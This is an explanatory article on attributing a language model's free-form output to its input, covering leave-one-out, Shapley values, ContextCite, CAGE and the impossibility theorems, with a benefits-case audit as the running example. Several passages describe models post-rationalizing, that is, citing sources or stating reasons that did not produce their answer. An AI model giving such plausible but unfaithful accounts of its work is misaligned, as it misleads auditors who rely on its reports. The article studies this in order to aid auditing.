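# Explaining Free-Form Output from Generative Models: Post-Hoc Attribution and Its Limits for Records and Audits

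## What has to be explained when a model writes text

Post-hoc attribution is a family of methods for explaining a language model's finished text by scoring how much each part of the model's input influenced it. Researchers developed these methods for systems that output a label or a number, and have since applied them to free-form output, meaning text that a model composes word by word, such as summaries, letters, case notes and advice. Organisations that use such models have a practical interest in the scores because someone may later ask why a particular text came out as it did, and a stored score seems to answer that question.

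For example, an AI assistant at a benefits office might read a claimant's file and draft a note for the caseworker that says "The claimant missed two appointments." The office keeps a log record, the stored data about that run. It contains the draft, a few highlighted sentences from the file, and the model's stated reason, which is that the attendance sheet shows two missed appointments. A year later the claimant disputes the note, and an internal or external auditor opens the record.

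The draft shows which words the model produced, but not why. The highlighted sentences may be the ones that led the model to write "missed two appointments", or a search tool may have matched them to the draft afterwards. The highlighting looks the same either way. The stated reason is more text from the same model. To judge any of this as evidence, the auditor needs some idea of how the model came to write the sentence.

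### One token at a time

A language model produces text in steps. At each step it takes in everything so far (the instructions, the file, the words already written) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, which engineers call sampling, adds it to the text, and starts the next step. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, write this as

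rᵢ ~ p( · | C, Q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

where C is the context (here, the file), Q is the query ("draft a note") and rᵢ is the i-th token of the response. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities at each step.

Suppose each word of the draft sentence is one token, and the five words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. "Missed" gets only 0.5 because "failed" and "did" were also reasonable ways to continue. The product of these probabilities is about 0.23, so the model would write this exact sentence in fewer than one run in four, even if nearly every run reported the same fact. For a note of 300 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the product is about two in a hundred trillion, so any particular note of that length is extremely improbable, even an ordinary one.

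An operator can narrow the draw with a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, but the experiments below show that the output often still varies between runs of the same prompt.

### Why a credit score is easier

*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a guide from the law firm Debevoise, describes an ordinary mortgage decision. An algorithm gives the application a score and a recommendation, an underwriter reviews the file, and a refusal letter lists the main reasons, such as a low credit score or too much debt for the applicant's income. The credit score itself is one number that a fixed procedure computes from a known list of inputs. The change in that number after removing two delinquent accounts from the list is a fair first measure of what those accounts contributed.

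Researchers developed feature attribution in this setting. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, define it as giving each input word a relevance score for its contribution to a prediction, which is either a class ("positive review") or a single next token. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, prefer the name input attribution, since "feature" is an odd word for a sentence in a document. The method needs a number whose changes it can measure, and the text of a case note doesn't provide one.

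The missing piece is a rule that turns a generated text into one number, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues call a scalarizer. If the provider exposes the model's probabilities, the scalarizer can measure how probable the original wording remains after someone alters the file. If the provider returns only text, it can measure how closely a new draft resembles the old one. These rules measure different things, so the meaning of the scores depends on which one is used. The auditor can't avoid this choice by listing every possible output with its probability, as one can with a handful of classes. Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023) point out in *TextGenSHAP* that the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible strings of five tokens, so a method can examine only a few of them.

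Many of those strings mean the same thing. "The claimant did not attend on two occasions" reports the same fact as the draft but shares few words with it. "The claimant missed ten appointments" differs from the draft by one word but could lead to someone losing their benefits. A scalarizer based on exact wording can register a large change in the first case and a small one in the second. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that states the moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers" and, after a document is removed from its training data, as "3,475,000 meters". The two answers mean the same thing. The paper proposes counting a document as influential only if removing it changes what the answer asserts. This is sensible, but the difficulty is then judging when two texts assert the same thing.

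Running the same prompt twice can produce different text, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI lab Thinking Machines, describes a test in which the lab asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The lab traced the differences to server load. A server handles requests in batches, the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, and rounding makes the sums differ very slightly. With software that keeps the order constant, all 1,000 texts matched. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, that software took 42 seconds for work that the standard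 version did in 26.

Those slight differences matter most where the model had real alternatives. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities across repeated runs of four models small enough for a single chip. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. In the invented example above, "missed", at 0.5, is the word in the range that moves. How often this changes the text varies by model. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in roughly 24% of exact repeats at temperature zero for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b, both small and now old. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer.

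An auditor who reruns the assistant a year later may therefore not see the disputed sentence again, and the model behind the service may have changed. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns researchers that commercial providers make unannounced changes that alter outputs over time, and recommends archiving the raw outputs. The explanation can change along with the text. Worledge and colleagues want attributions to be repeatable for this reason, and give the example of a legal service that has to document where its advice came from.

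The Feynman test also shows how early words steer later ones, since every text that split at token 103 continued from its own version. Suppose the benefits note continues, "She has shown little engagement with the process." That sentence may depend more on the draft's previous sentence than on any page of the file. Cohen-Wang and colleagues let a user select one statement and score the file for its influence on it, while holding the earlier part of the response fixed. This is reasonable, but if the attendance sheet led to "missed two appointments", and that phrase led to "little engagement", the sheet can get a low score for the second sentence because the method kept the intermediate phrase in place.

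All of this takes more computation when inputs are long. Enouen and colleagues compare older classification tasks, which had inputs of around a hundred tokens, with document tasks, which have around ten thousand and use models about a hundred times larger. Attribution methods score parts of the input, called sources, which can be words, sentences or whole documents. Most methods rerun the model with some sources removed or replaced, which is called ablation. A file of 98 sentences has about 3 × 10²⁹ possible subsets, so every practical method tests only a small sample of them.

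Someone also has to decide what counts as the input. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) defines the context as something that can include retrieved documents, worked examples and earlier dialogue. Monteiro Paes and colleagues let the user exclude the fixed parts of a prompt from the scoring, reasoning that they are usually of no interest, but they might matter in an audit. If the office's instructions include a sample note that reads "The claimant missed two appointments", that sentence in the output may have come from the sample, and scores that cover only the claimant's file cannot show this.

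A statement may also have no source in the input, because a model can draw on in-weight knowledge, which it learned in training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that attribution to the context should then credit no source. That is useful to an auditor, since a claim about a particular person ought to rest on that person's file. But attribution scores can also be low when the file and the training data both contain a fact, such as a benefit rule, because the model may use the file even if it could have stated the fact without it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models still named the sentiment of a text after researchers had removed every word that expressed it. If removing a sentence changes nothing, the model didn't need that sentence, but it may still have used it.

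### What the log may hold

The highlighted sentences in the benefits record are most naturally read as input attribution, in which each source gets a score and those above some threshold are highlighted. They could equally be citations, which point the reader to passages that back up a statement. Worledge and colleagues called these two ideas contributive and corroborative attribution. Corroborative attribution names sources that support a statement, as an ordinary citation does, whether or not the model used them. Contributive attribution names the sources that caused the model to write the statement. Worledge and colleagues used the term only for training documents, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended it to material in the prompt, which is the sense that matters for a case file.

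Contributive and corroborative methods differ most clearly when the draft is wrong. Suppose the attendance sheet has an entry for 4 March that reads "did not attend" and one for 18 March that reads "cancelled by office", and the model counted both as absences. A contributive method that works should highlight both entries, so the auditor can see the misreading at once. A corroborative method finds nothing in the file that supports the draft's count of two. Suppose instead that both entries read "did not attend", and that a letter further back in the file also mentions the two absences but had no effect on the draft. A corroborative method can correctly cite the letter, but a contributive method should give it a score near zero.

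Corroborative and contributive claims also take different work to check. Worledge and colleagues observe that corroboration does not depend on the model, since the same citation would support the same sentence if another system had written it. An auditor can check the citation a year later by reading the file. Testing a contributive claim requires running the model with the source removed, so the auditor needs the same model and the full input.

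A citation can be correct and still mislead about where a statement came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" to a question about Germany's capital. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and giving them to the model with the question.) The model may have taken the answer from the document it cites. It may also have known the answer from training and then found a document that agrees. This is called post-rationalization, which means attaching a citation or reason to an answer reached without it. Worse, the model may cite a document just because it contains the word "Berlin". Rewarding models for right answers doesn't seem to stop post-rationalization. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared search agents trained this way with the models they started from, and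 found no change in citation faithfulness distinguishable from zero. The training objective did not measure whether the sentence came from the cited passage.

The line about the attendance sheet is a self-explanation, meaning a reason for an output that the model itself writes before, with or after that output. A reason can influence the draft only if it comes first, because the model then conditions on it, and even then the draft need not follow from it. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that the model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to a record of how it reached that answer, and that asking for an explanation can itself change the answer. They suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to assess. The auditor can do that here by looking at the attendance sheet, which will show whether the reason is true of the file but not whether it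 influenced the draft.

Researchers distinguish these with the terms faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) adopts definitions in which faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. "The attendance sheet shows two missed appointments" is highly plausible because a caseworker would look there. If the model copied the sentence from the sample note in its instructions, the explanation is unfaithful, even if the sheet does show two absences. Highlighting has the same weakness, because two highlighted lines on an attendance sheet would satisfy most readers regardless of what had produced the highlights.

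Training-data attribution traces an output to documents the model learned from, and mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside the model. Neither addresses which part of this file led to this sentence.

Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending and believes the explanation attached to it. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that the demand for friendly interfaces pushes developers towards explanations that read well, perhaps at the expense of accuracy. Explanations can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect none to be perfectly faithful, because each one simplifies what it describes, and they ask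 for faithfulness to be measured by degree instead of as a yes or no. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that faithfulness depended on the type of explanation, the model and the task, so a good result for one model on film reviews is weak evidence about another model's notes on benefits claimants.

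## How attribution scores for generated text are computed

Suppose the auditor of the benefits record wants to know which entries in the file led the assistant to write "The claimant missed two appointments." Computing a score with any method requires choosing which text to explain, how to turn that text into a number, how to divide the file into parts, and what to substitute for a part the method removes. Each choice changes what the score means, but these choices are easy to overlook because software often makes them by default.

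### What to measure and what to remove

The text to explain can be the whole note, one sentence, a few words, or even text the model never wrote. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source library from Meta that scores how each part of a prompt affects the likelihood of any wording the user supplies. In one example, the prompt describes Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and ends with "His personal interests include", and the continuation to explain is "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". The city scored 1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking, so it made golf more likely and the other two less likely. These scores add up to about −0.07, so a single score for all three hobbies would suggest that the city hardly mattered. Similarly, a single set of scores for a whole case note can hide what drove a disputed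 sentence.

The next choice is the scalarizer. If the provider exposes the model's probabilities, the user can alter the file, feed the model the original sentence, and read off how probable each of its tokens still is. Monteiro Paes and colleagues average the logarithms:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

where x is the altered input and y is the original text of ℓ tokens. Captum adds up the logarithms instead. For any one text the average and the sum rank the sources in the same order, though scores for texts of different lengths are then hard to compare. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the logit, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of the whole statement. Going from a probability of 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 0.1 to the logarithm but 2.4 to the logit, so a source that takes the model from fairly sure to nearly certain counts for much more on the logit scale.

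The model generates no new text in this procedure, so random sampling adds no noise to the scores. However, the scalarizer needs the probabilities of the original words, which can become very improbable when a key sentence is removed. A service that returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens may leave these words out, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume access to probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

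If the provider returns only text, the scalarizer has to compare the new note with the old one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several comparisons. One converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the angle between the two. BERTScore makes a similar comparison token by token. BARTScore uses a second model to estimate how probable the old text is, given the new one. Another comparison uses a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, and it is the most directly aimed at the difference between "missed two appointments" and "missed ten appointments".

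These scalarizers can rank the same sources differently. In tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the rank correlation between BERTScore and a score closely related to BARTScore was 0.75 for one model's news summaries and 0.83 for another model's answers to questions, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The log-probability rankings clearly differed from all the others. They recommend log-probability where it is available and BERTScore as its best substitute, but they tested two models with fewer than a billion parameters each, which is very small by current standards.

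The user also has to divide the input into sources. Single tokens are often a poor choice. For example, removing "Palm" from "Palm Coast" leaves a city that does not exist. Captum lets the user define phrases or sentences as sources and group related ones, such as a city and its state, under a single score.

Scores depend just as much on what replaces a removed source. In the Captum example, Sarah replaces Dave and Seattle replaces Palm Coast, so the score for Dave measures its effect compared with Sarah. In the benefits file, deleting "did not attend" shows what the model would write with no entry for that day, while changing it to "attended" shows what it would write about a claimant who came. A caseworker would probably find the second comparison more useful, but someone has to write the replacement. Deletion is simpler, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues use it, though they warn that it can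 change the meaning of the remaining text. In their example, the text says that John lives in Boston, then that Charlie lives in New York, then "He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

A small example shows how the algorithms differ. The file has three sentences. Sentence A, on the attendance sheet, and sentence B, in a letter, both report the two missed appointments. Sentence C is a minor note that the claimant can be hard to reach. The log-probability of the draft sentence is −14 when the file is empty, or about one chance in 1.2 million. It rises by 10 if the file contains A or B or both, and by 2 if the file contains C. It is −2 with all three sentences, or about one chance in seven.

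Leave-one-out removes each source in turn and records the drop:

score of source i = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

Here R is the text to explain, Q is the query, C is the context and sᵢ is the i-th source. Without sentence A, the model can still use sentence B, so the log-probability stays at −2 and A scores 0. B scores 0 for the same reason. Removing sentence C lowers the log-probability by 2, so it scores 2. Leave-one-out therefore ranks the minor note first and scores the two sentences that report the fact at 0.

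The arithmetic is correct because the model needed only one of A and B, but the scores are not a list of what the model relied on. If the user had grouped A and B as one source, that source would have scored 10. To do that, however, the user would have to know in advance which parts of the file repeat each other.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. The method adds the sources to an empty file one at a time, in some order, and credits each source with the change it makes on arrival. It then averages over all possible orders. Miglani and colleagues give the equivalent formula

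φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of sources that leaves out source i, |S| is the number of sources in the set, d is the total number, and f is the scalarizer. In the example, A arrives before B in half of the orders and adds 10. In the other half B has already arrived, and A adds nothing. A therefore scores 5, and so does B. C always adds 2. The scores sum to 12, which is the whole rise from the empty file to the full one.

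A long file has too many subsets for the exact calculation, so the software samples random orders of the sources and averages over them. Each order takes about one run per source.

Enouen and colleagues adapted this to cases where nobody has listed the possible outputs in advance. They treat each source as a voter and each text the model produces in any run as a candidate. A source gets credit for a candidate when adding the source raises that candidate's probability. This works well for short answers to questions, where many altered inputs lead to the same few words. A 300-token case note would be harder, because nearly every altered input would produce a new candidate.

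They also tested a variant called the Banzhaf value, in which every other source is present with a fixed probability. At 50%, sentence A in the example would again score 5. At 10%, one of the settings they used, B would usually be absent and A would score 9. Each score is an average over a different collection of incomplete files, so none of them is the true influence of A.

### Fitting a line to random removals

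ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, estimates all the scores together. It makes a number of altered files, keeping or dropping each sentence with equal probability. For each altered file it computes the probability of the original statement and converts it to a logit. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the logit from the list of sentences present:

predicted logit = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

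Here vⱼ is 1 if sentence j is in the file and 0 if it is not. The weight wⱼ is the sentence's attribution score, and the intercept b is the prediction for an empty file.

With only 32 altered files and 98 sentences, ordinary least squares could not settle on one set of weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore use LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights. It minimises

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − prediction for file i)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

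where yᵢ is the measured logit for file i, n is the number of altered files and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which they fix at 0.01. The penalty pushes the weights of unimportant sentences to exactly zero. This makes sense if a statement depends on only a few sentences, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this was usually so in news summaries and question answering. In that case the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the file's length. The same 32 runs also serve for every statement in the note, so scoring a second sentence costs very little.

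The example is small enough to fit by hand. At these probabilities the logit and the log-probability differ by less than 0.15, so the fit can use log-probabilities, measured relative to the empty file's −14. Least squares over all eight possible files gives weights of 5, 5 and 2, with an intercept of 2.5. (LASSO with the penalty above would shrink the weights slightly, to 4.96, 4.96 and 1.96.) These weights match the Shapley values, but the formula predicts 2.5 + 5 + 5 + 2 = 14.5 for the full file instead of the true 12. It can't represent that B adds nothing once A is there, so it overestimates for files that contain both A and B or neither, and underestimates for files that contain only one of them.

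The full file is the one the assistant actually read, so this error matters to an auditor. Kernel SHAP, another regression method, avoids it by giving each altered file the weight

(d − 1) / [ (number of subsets of size k) × k × (d − k) ]

where k is the number of sentences present. The weight becomes infinite for the empty file and the full file, which forces the line through both, and the fitted weights are then the Shapley values. Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose equal weights because these predicted the effects of removals better in their tests, especially with few runs.

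Shapley values and the least-squares weights differ when more sentences repeat the same fact. With four copies, each has a Shapley value of 10/4, or 2.5. In the regression, a copy gets credit only for files in which the other three are all missing, so its weight is 10/8, or 1.25, which is less than the minor note's 2. With six copies, each copy's Shapley value also falls below 2. Case files repeat important facts in letters, call logs and summaries, and every repetition lowers the scores of the sentences that report them.

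Cohen-Wang and colleagues also suspect that the linear formula fails when many sources contain the same information. They suggest leaving a few altered files out when fitting the formula, then checking its predictions on those files.

Leave-one-out scores A and B at 0 when they are duplicates, but it would also do so if neither affected the output. For example, the model might write the sentence without the file because the office's instructions include a sample note with the same words. Removing A or B would then change nothing, whether or not the other is present, so Shapley values and least squares would also score both at 0. One extra run with the whole file removed would distinguish the two cases, because the log-probability falls by 12 if A and B are duplicates and hardly changes if the model doesn't need the file.

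### Long files

MExGen, the framework of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, saves computation by scoring larger units of text first and subdividing only some of them. In their summarization experiments, it scored whole sentences, selected at most three with high scores, and split those into phrases of up to ten tokens, which it then scored. Enouen and colleagues similarly go from documents to sentences to words.

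Within each round, MExGen can use leave-one-out or one of two methods that limit how much they remove. C-LIME fits a linear formula as ContextCite does, but it uses about ten altered files per source and removes no more than three sources at once. L-SHAP estimates something like a Shapley value by looking only at a source's neighbours, which in the experiments meant the two on each side:

score of source i = Σ [ S(file without A) − S(file without A and i) ] / (number of sets the size of A)

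where A is any set of up to two neighbours, including the empty set.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues keep the altered files close to the original because earlier work found that this made the scores more accurate for that file. However, their methods can miss duplicates. If the attendance sheet is on page 2 and the letter on page 9, L-SHAP never removes both together, so it gives both sentences a score of 0. C-LIME would use about 980 altered files for 98 sentences, but on average fewer than one of them would lack both A and B. ContextCite drops half the file's sentences each time, so about 8 of its 32 runs would lack both, but its scores are therefore based on files the assistant would never normally see.

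*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) speeds up leave-one-out itself. It stores the model's intermediate results for the input that comes before the removed source, which saves about half the computation and leaves the scores the same apart from rounding. It also scores paragraphs before sentences, and uses a smaller model from the same family in place of the original. Together these steps can make the calculation more than 300 times faster. Scoring paragraphs first assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores, and on one set of questions the two had a correlation of 0.97. Duplicates break this assumption. If A and B are in the same paragraph, the paragraph scores 10 but each sentence scores 0. If they are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs score 0 for that fact, and the search may discard them before it reaches the sentences.

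### Gradients and cheaper scores

Someone with access to the model's weights can compute scores from gradients, without removing any of the input. A gradient measures how quickly the log-probability changes when the input changes very slightly. It is computed on the embeddings that represent words inside the model, because words themselves can't change by small amounts. The simplest method, saliency, uses the gradient at the original input as the score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested a version that adds up the absolute sizes of the gradients over a source's tokens. This sum measures how sensitive the output is to a source, but not whether the source made the statement more or less likely.

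Integrated Gradients follows the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input B, such as a blank text, to the real input X:

φᵢ = (Xᵢ − Bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (B + α(X − B)) dα

In the example, let a, b and c vary from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and suppose the log-probability rises smoothly as 10(a + b − ab) + 2c. The gradient for A is 10(1 − b), which is 0 with the full file because b is 1. Plain gradients therefore give 0, 0 and 2, the same as leave-one-out. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the path from the empty file to the full one. The gradient for A falls steadily from 10 to 0 along this path, averaging 5, so the scores are 5, 5 and 2. A real model's log-probability may not change this smoothly, and the intermediate points on the path do not correspond to any possible text.

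Two scores that require less computation produce highlights that look the same. One adds up attention weights, the numbers that set how much the model draws on each earlier token at each layer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this nearly matched ContextCite for one model and did poorly for another. The other compares the embedding of each source with that of the statement. Computing this score doesn't involve running the assistant's model, so it can find a passage that resembles the statement but provides no evidence that the passage caused it.

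The methods differ widely in the access and computation they need. The counts below are for one round of scoring on a file of 98 sentences.

| Method | Access to the model | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Probabilities, or text alone with a similarity scalarizer | 99 |
| Shapley values from sampled orders | Same as leave-one-out | About 98 for each order |
| ContextCite | Probabilities of the original statement | 32 |
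| C-LIME | Same as leave-one-out | About 980 |
| L-SHAP | Same as leave-one-out | Up to 2,156, fewer if the software reuses repeated runs |
| Gradient size | Model weights | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Model weights | One forward and one backward pass for each step along the path |
| Embedding similarity | None | None |

An outside auditor who can only send prompts to a commercial service is usually limited to the methods that work from text alone. With these methods, the service generates a new note on each run, and random differences between the notes add noise to the scores.

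### Influence through text already written

Holding the earlier part of a note fixed hides any influence that passes through it, as with the attendance sheet and the sentence about "little engagement". Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit of ContextCite, using the example of a response that gives a man's birth year, taken from the context, and then his age. The age follows from the year already written, so it may appear to have no source.

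Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE that traces these indirect routes. It applies an existing attribution method to each generated token or sentence, scoring both the prompt and everything the model has already written. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the scores for each generated part sum to 1. The result is a graph in which arrows run from earlier text to later text. To find the total influence of a part of the prompt, CAGE multiplies the scores along each route and adds up the routes. If the matrix A holds the direct scores, the totals are

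Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, A² covers routes with one intermediate stop, A³ those with two, and so on.

Suppose the first sentence of the note gets 0.9 of its influence from the attendance sheet and 0.1 from the rest of the input. The second gets 0.8 from the first sentence, 0.1 from the sheet and 0.1 from the rest. Scoring only the prompt's direct influence on the second sentence would give the sheet and the rest 0.1 each. CAGE also counts influence passed through the first sentence, so it gives the sheet 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 and the rest 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. Walker and Ewetz report an average improvement of up to 40% in their own tests of faithfulness on multi-step reasoning tasks.

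CAGE drops negative scores, so an entry that made "missed" less likely, such as "cancelled by office", gets no score, though it may be the entry the auditor needs to see. Walker and Ewetz explain that negative values would cancel out and make the totals unstable. CAGE also scales the scores to add up to 1, so raw scores of 10 and 5 become 0.67 and 0.33, and so do raw scores of 0.02 and 0.01. Even if a generated sentence hardly depended on the input, its scaled scores would still add up to 1, and the user couldn't tell from them that the sentence has no source in the input.

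Having the model write a new note from an altered file and comparing it with the original also captures indirect influence, but less precisely. The alteration can affect the second sentence directly, or by changing the first sentence, which the second depends on. The similarity score reflects both effects but can't separate them.

### Explaining many drafts at once

The methods so far explain one particular text, but an auditor may care more about what the assistant tends to write. Drafts vary between runs, so a difference between one draft from the original file and one from an altered file may be due to chance.

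Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, therefore compare whole collections of outputs. Their method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis, replaces a word with one of its nearest neighbours in meaning and samples many outputs from both the original and the altered prompt. It converts the outputs to embeddings and calculates the energy distance:

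E = 2 × (average distance between the groups) − (average distance within the first group) − (average distance within the second)

If the outputs are 0.3 apart between groups and 0.2 apart within each group, the energy distance is 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2. If the replacement has no effect, the distances between and within groups are about equal and the result is close to 0. A statistical test then estimates how often chance would produce a difference that large. The method repeats this for several neighbours of each word and averages the results. It needs only the model's text output and a way to compute embeddings, but a ten-word prompt with three neighbours per word would take 620 runs at 20 samples for each version of the prompt, including the original.

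These scores measure sensitivity to small changes in wording, not reliance on a fact. Replacing "missed" with "skipped" might leave the notes unchanged even if the case depended on that entry. The method is better suited to finding words that affect the output but shouldn't. In one of the paper's examples, the answers to a request for legal advice were sensitive to the person's name.

Rauba and colleagues' clinical example is less convincing because they take the lack of a statistically significant effect for any of the five top-ranked words as confirmation that the model is stable. A test with few samples can easily miss a real effect. In another test, their word rankings for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had a rank correlation of only 0.14. Liu and colleagues had much better results with stand-in models, but they used models from one family and scored the same response with each. Scores from a stand-in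 should come with evidence that it matches the model that wrote the text.

Sometimes an auditor asks about a property of the drafts, such as whether they describe the claimant as uncooperative. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, look for the smallest parts of a prompt whose removal makes such a property less common. Their method needs a classifier that detects the property and a threshold for how common it can be. It samples several outputs from the original prompt and checks that the property exceeds the threshold. It then replaces each word or sentence in turn with underscores, samples again, and records which replacements bring the result below the threshold. If single replacements don't yield enough explanations, it tries combinations, starting with the smallest. A combination counts as an explanation only if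 no smaller part of it would bring the result below the threshold.

In an introductory example, GPT-2, an early language model, generated 100 responses to a prompt for a horrible short story about a dog. Their average sentiment was negative. When the word "horrible" was removed from the prompt, the average became positive, although many of the stories were still negative. "Horrible" therefore explains the negative average, but a user who asked what would make very negative stories rare would have received a different answer, or possibly none.

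Searching combinations helps with duplicates. If seven in ten drafts call the claimant uncooperative, hiding A or B alone may change little, while hiding both may reduce the figure to one in ten. The pair is then the explanation. The same behaviour can also have several valid explanations. In a study of news articles that models wrote from headlines, Goethals and colleagues looked for up to five explanations of each right-leaning result. They found an average of about three for one model and nearly five for the other, most of them a single word.

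Some of those could be chance findings. For political leaning, the method drew ten outputs per test, and the threshold in the printed example was five in ten. Suppose the true rate for a prompt is 60% and hiding a certain word has no effect. The count would still fall below five about one time in six, and the method would report the word as an explanation. A headline with ten such words would probably produce at least one false explanation. The prompt in that example had a measured rate of 80%, where this error would be much rarer. Drawing 100 outputs, the number used for toxic language, would reduce the one-in-six chance to below 2%, but testing each sentence in a 98-sentence file once would then require 9,900 drafts.

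## What has been proved about attribution scores

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a large family of attribution scores can't, in general, support conclusions about what a model would do with a different input. People tend to read the scores this way. If the attendance sheet scores high, an auditor will probably conclude that the assistant would have written something else without it. The paper cites an analysis of clinical trials, which computed Shapley values for the rules on who may enter a trial and concluded that rules with values near zero had no effect on the survival result. According to the theorem, that conclusion does not follow from the scores.

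### Complete and linear scores

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its average output for a baseline:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − average of f(X)

where f is the model, x is the actual input, φⱼ is the score of feature j and X is drawn from the baseline. The Shapley values for the three-sentence file in the previous section fit this definition, since 5 + 5 + 2 is the whole rise of 12 from the empty file. Leave-one-out, which gave 0, 0 and 2, does not.

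Some models' output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. For these models, a linear attribution method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Shapley values are complete and linear, and so is Integrated Gradients for reasonably smooth models.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading a score as a statistical test. Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls as an applicant's income goes up a little. The user sees only the scores and may apply any rule to them. Specificity is the probability that the rule answers "rises" when the output does rise, and sensitivity is the probability that it answers "falls" when the output falls. Both are worst-case figures over all the models the user considers possible. For any complete and linear method, and any rule,

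specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5. Always answering "falls" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No rule that uses attribution scores can guarantee more than these two rules, which don't use them.

The proof depends on the baseline. If a model responds to only one feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the output at x minus the average output over the baseline, which includes inputs far from x. A flexible model can have any shape near x and still get any score, because its outputs far from x can change the average. One model's output can therefore rise at x while another's falls, even though the feature scores 0 in both, so they can't be distinguished by any rule based on these scores. The proof only requires models that can represent functions made of a few straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks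 can. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so its scores do show how it behaves near x.

A simple function shows how a user can misread an attribution score. Let f(x) = x² − x, let the actual input be 1, and let the baseline be −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The output is 0 at the actual input and 1.44 and −0.16 at the baseline points. The baseline outputs average 0.64, so x scores −0.64. A user might infer that raising x lowers the output, but at x = 1.1 the output rises to 0.11. The score correctly compares the actual input with the baseline, but it doesn't measure the effect of raising x from 1. Bilodeau and colleagues studied functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For the baselines in their proof, which average zero, the score had the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time.

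The plain gradient gives the correct answer in this example because it measures the slope at x. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether a model responds to small enough changes in a feature, though it can fail for larger changes.

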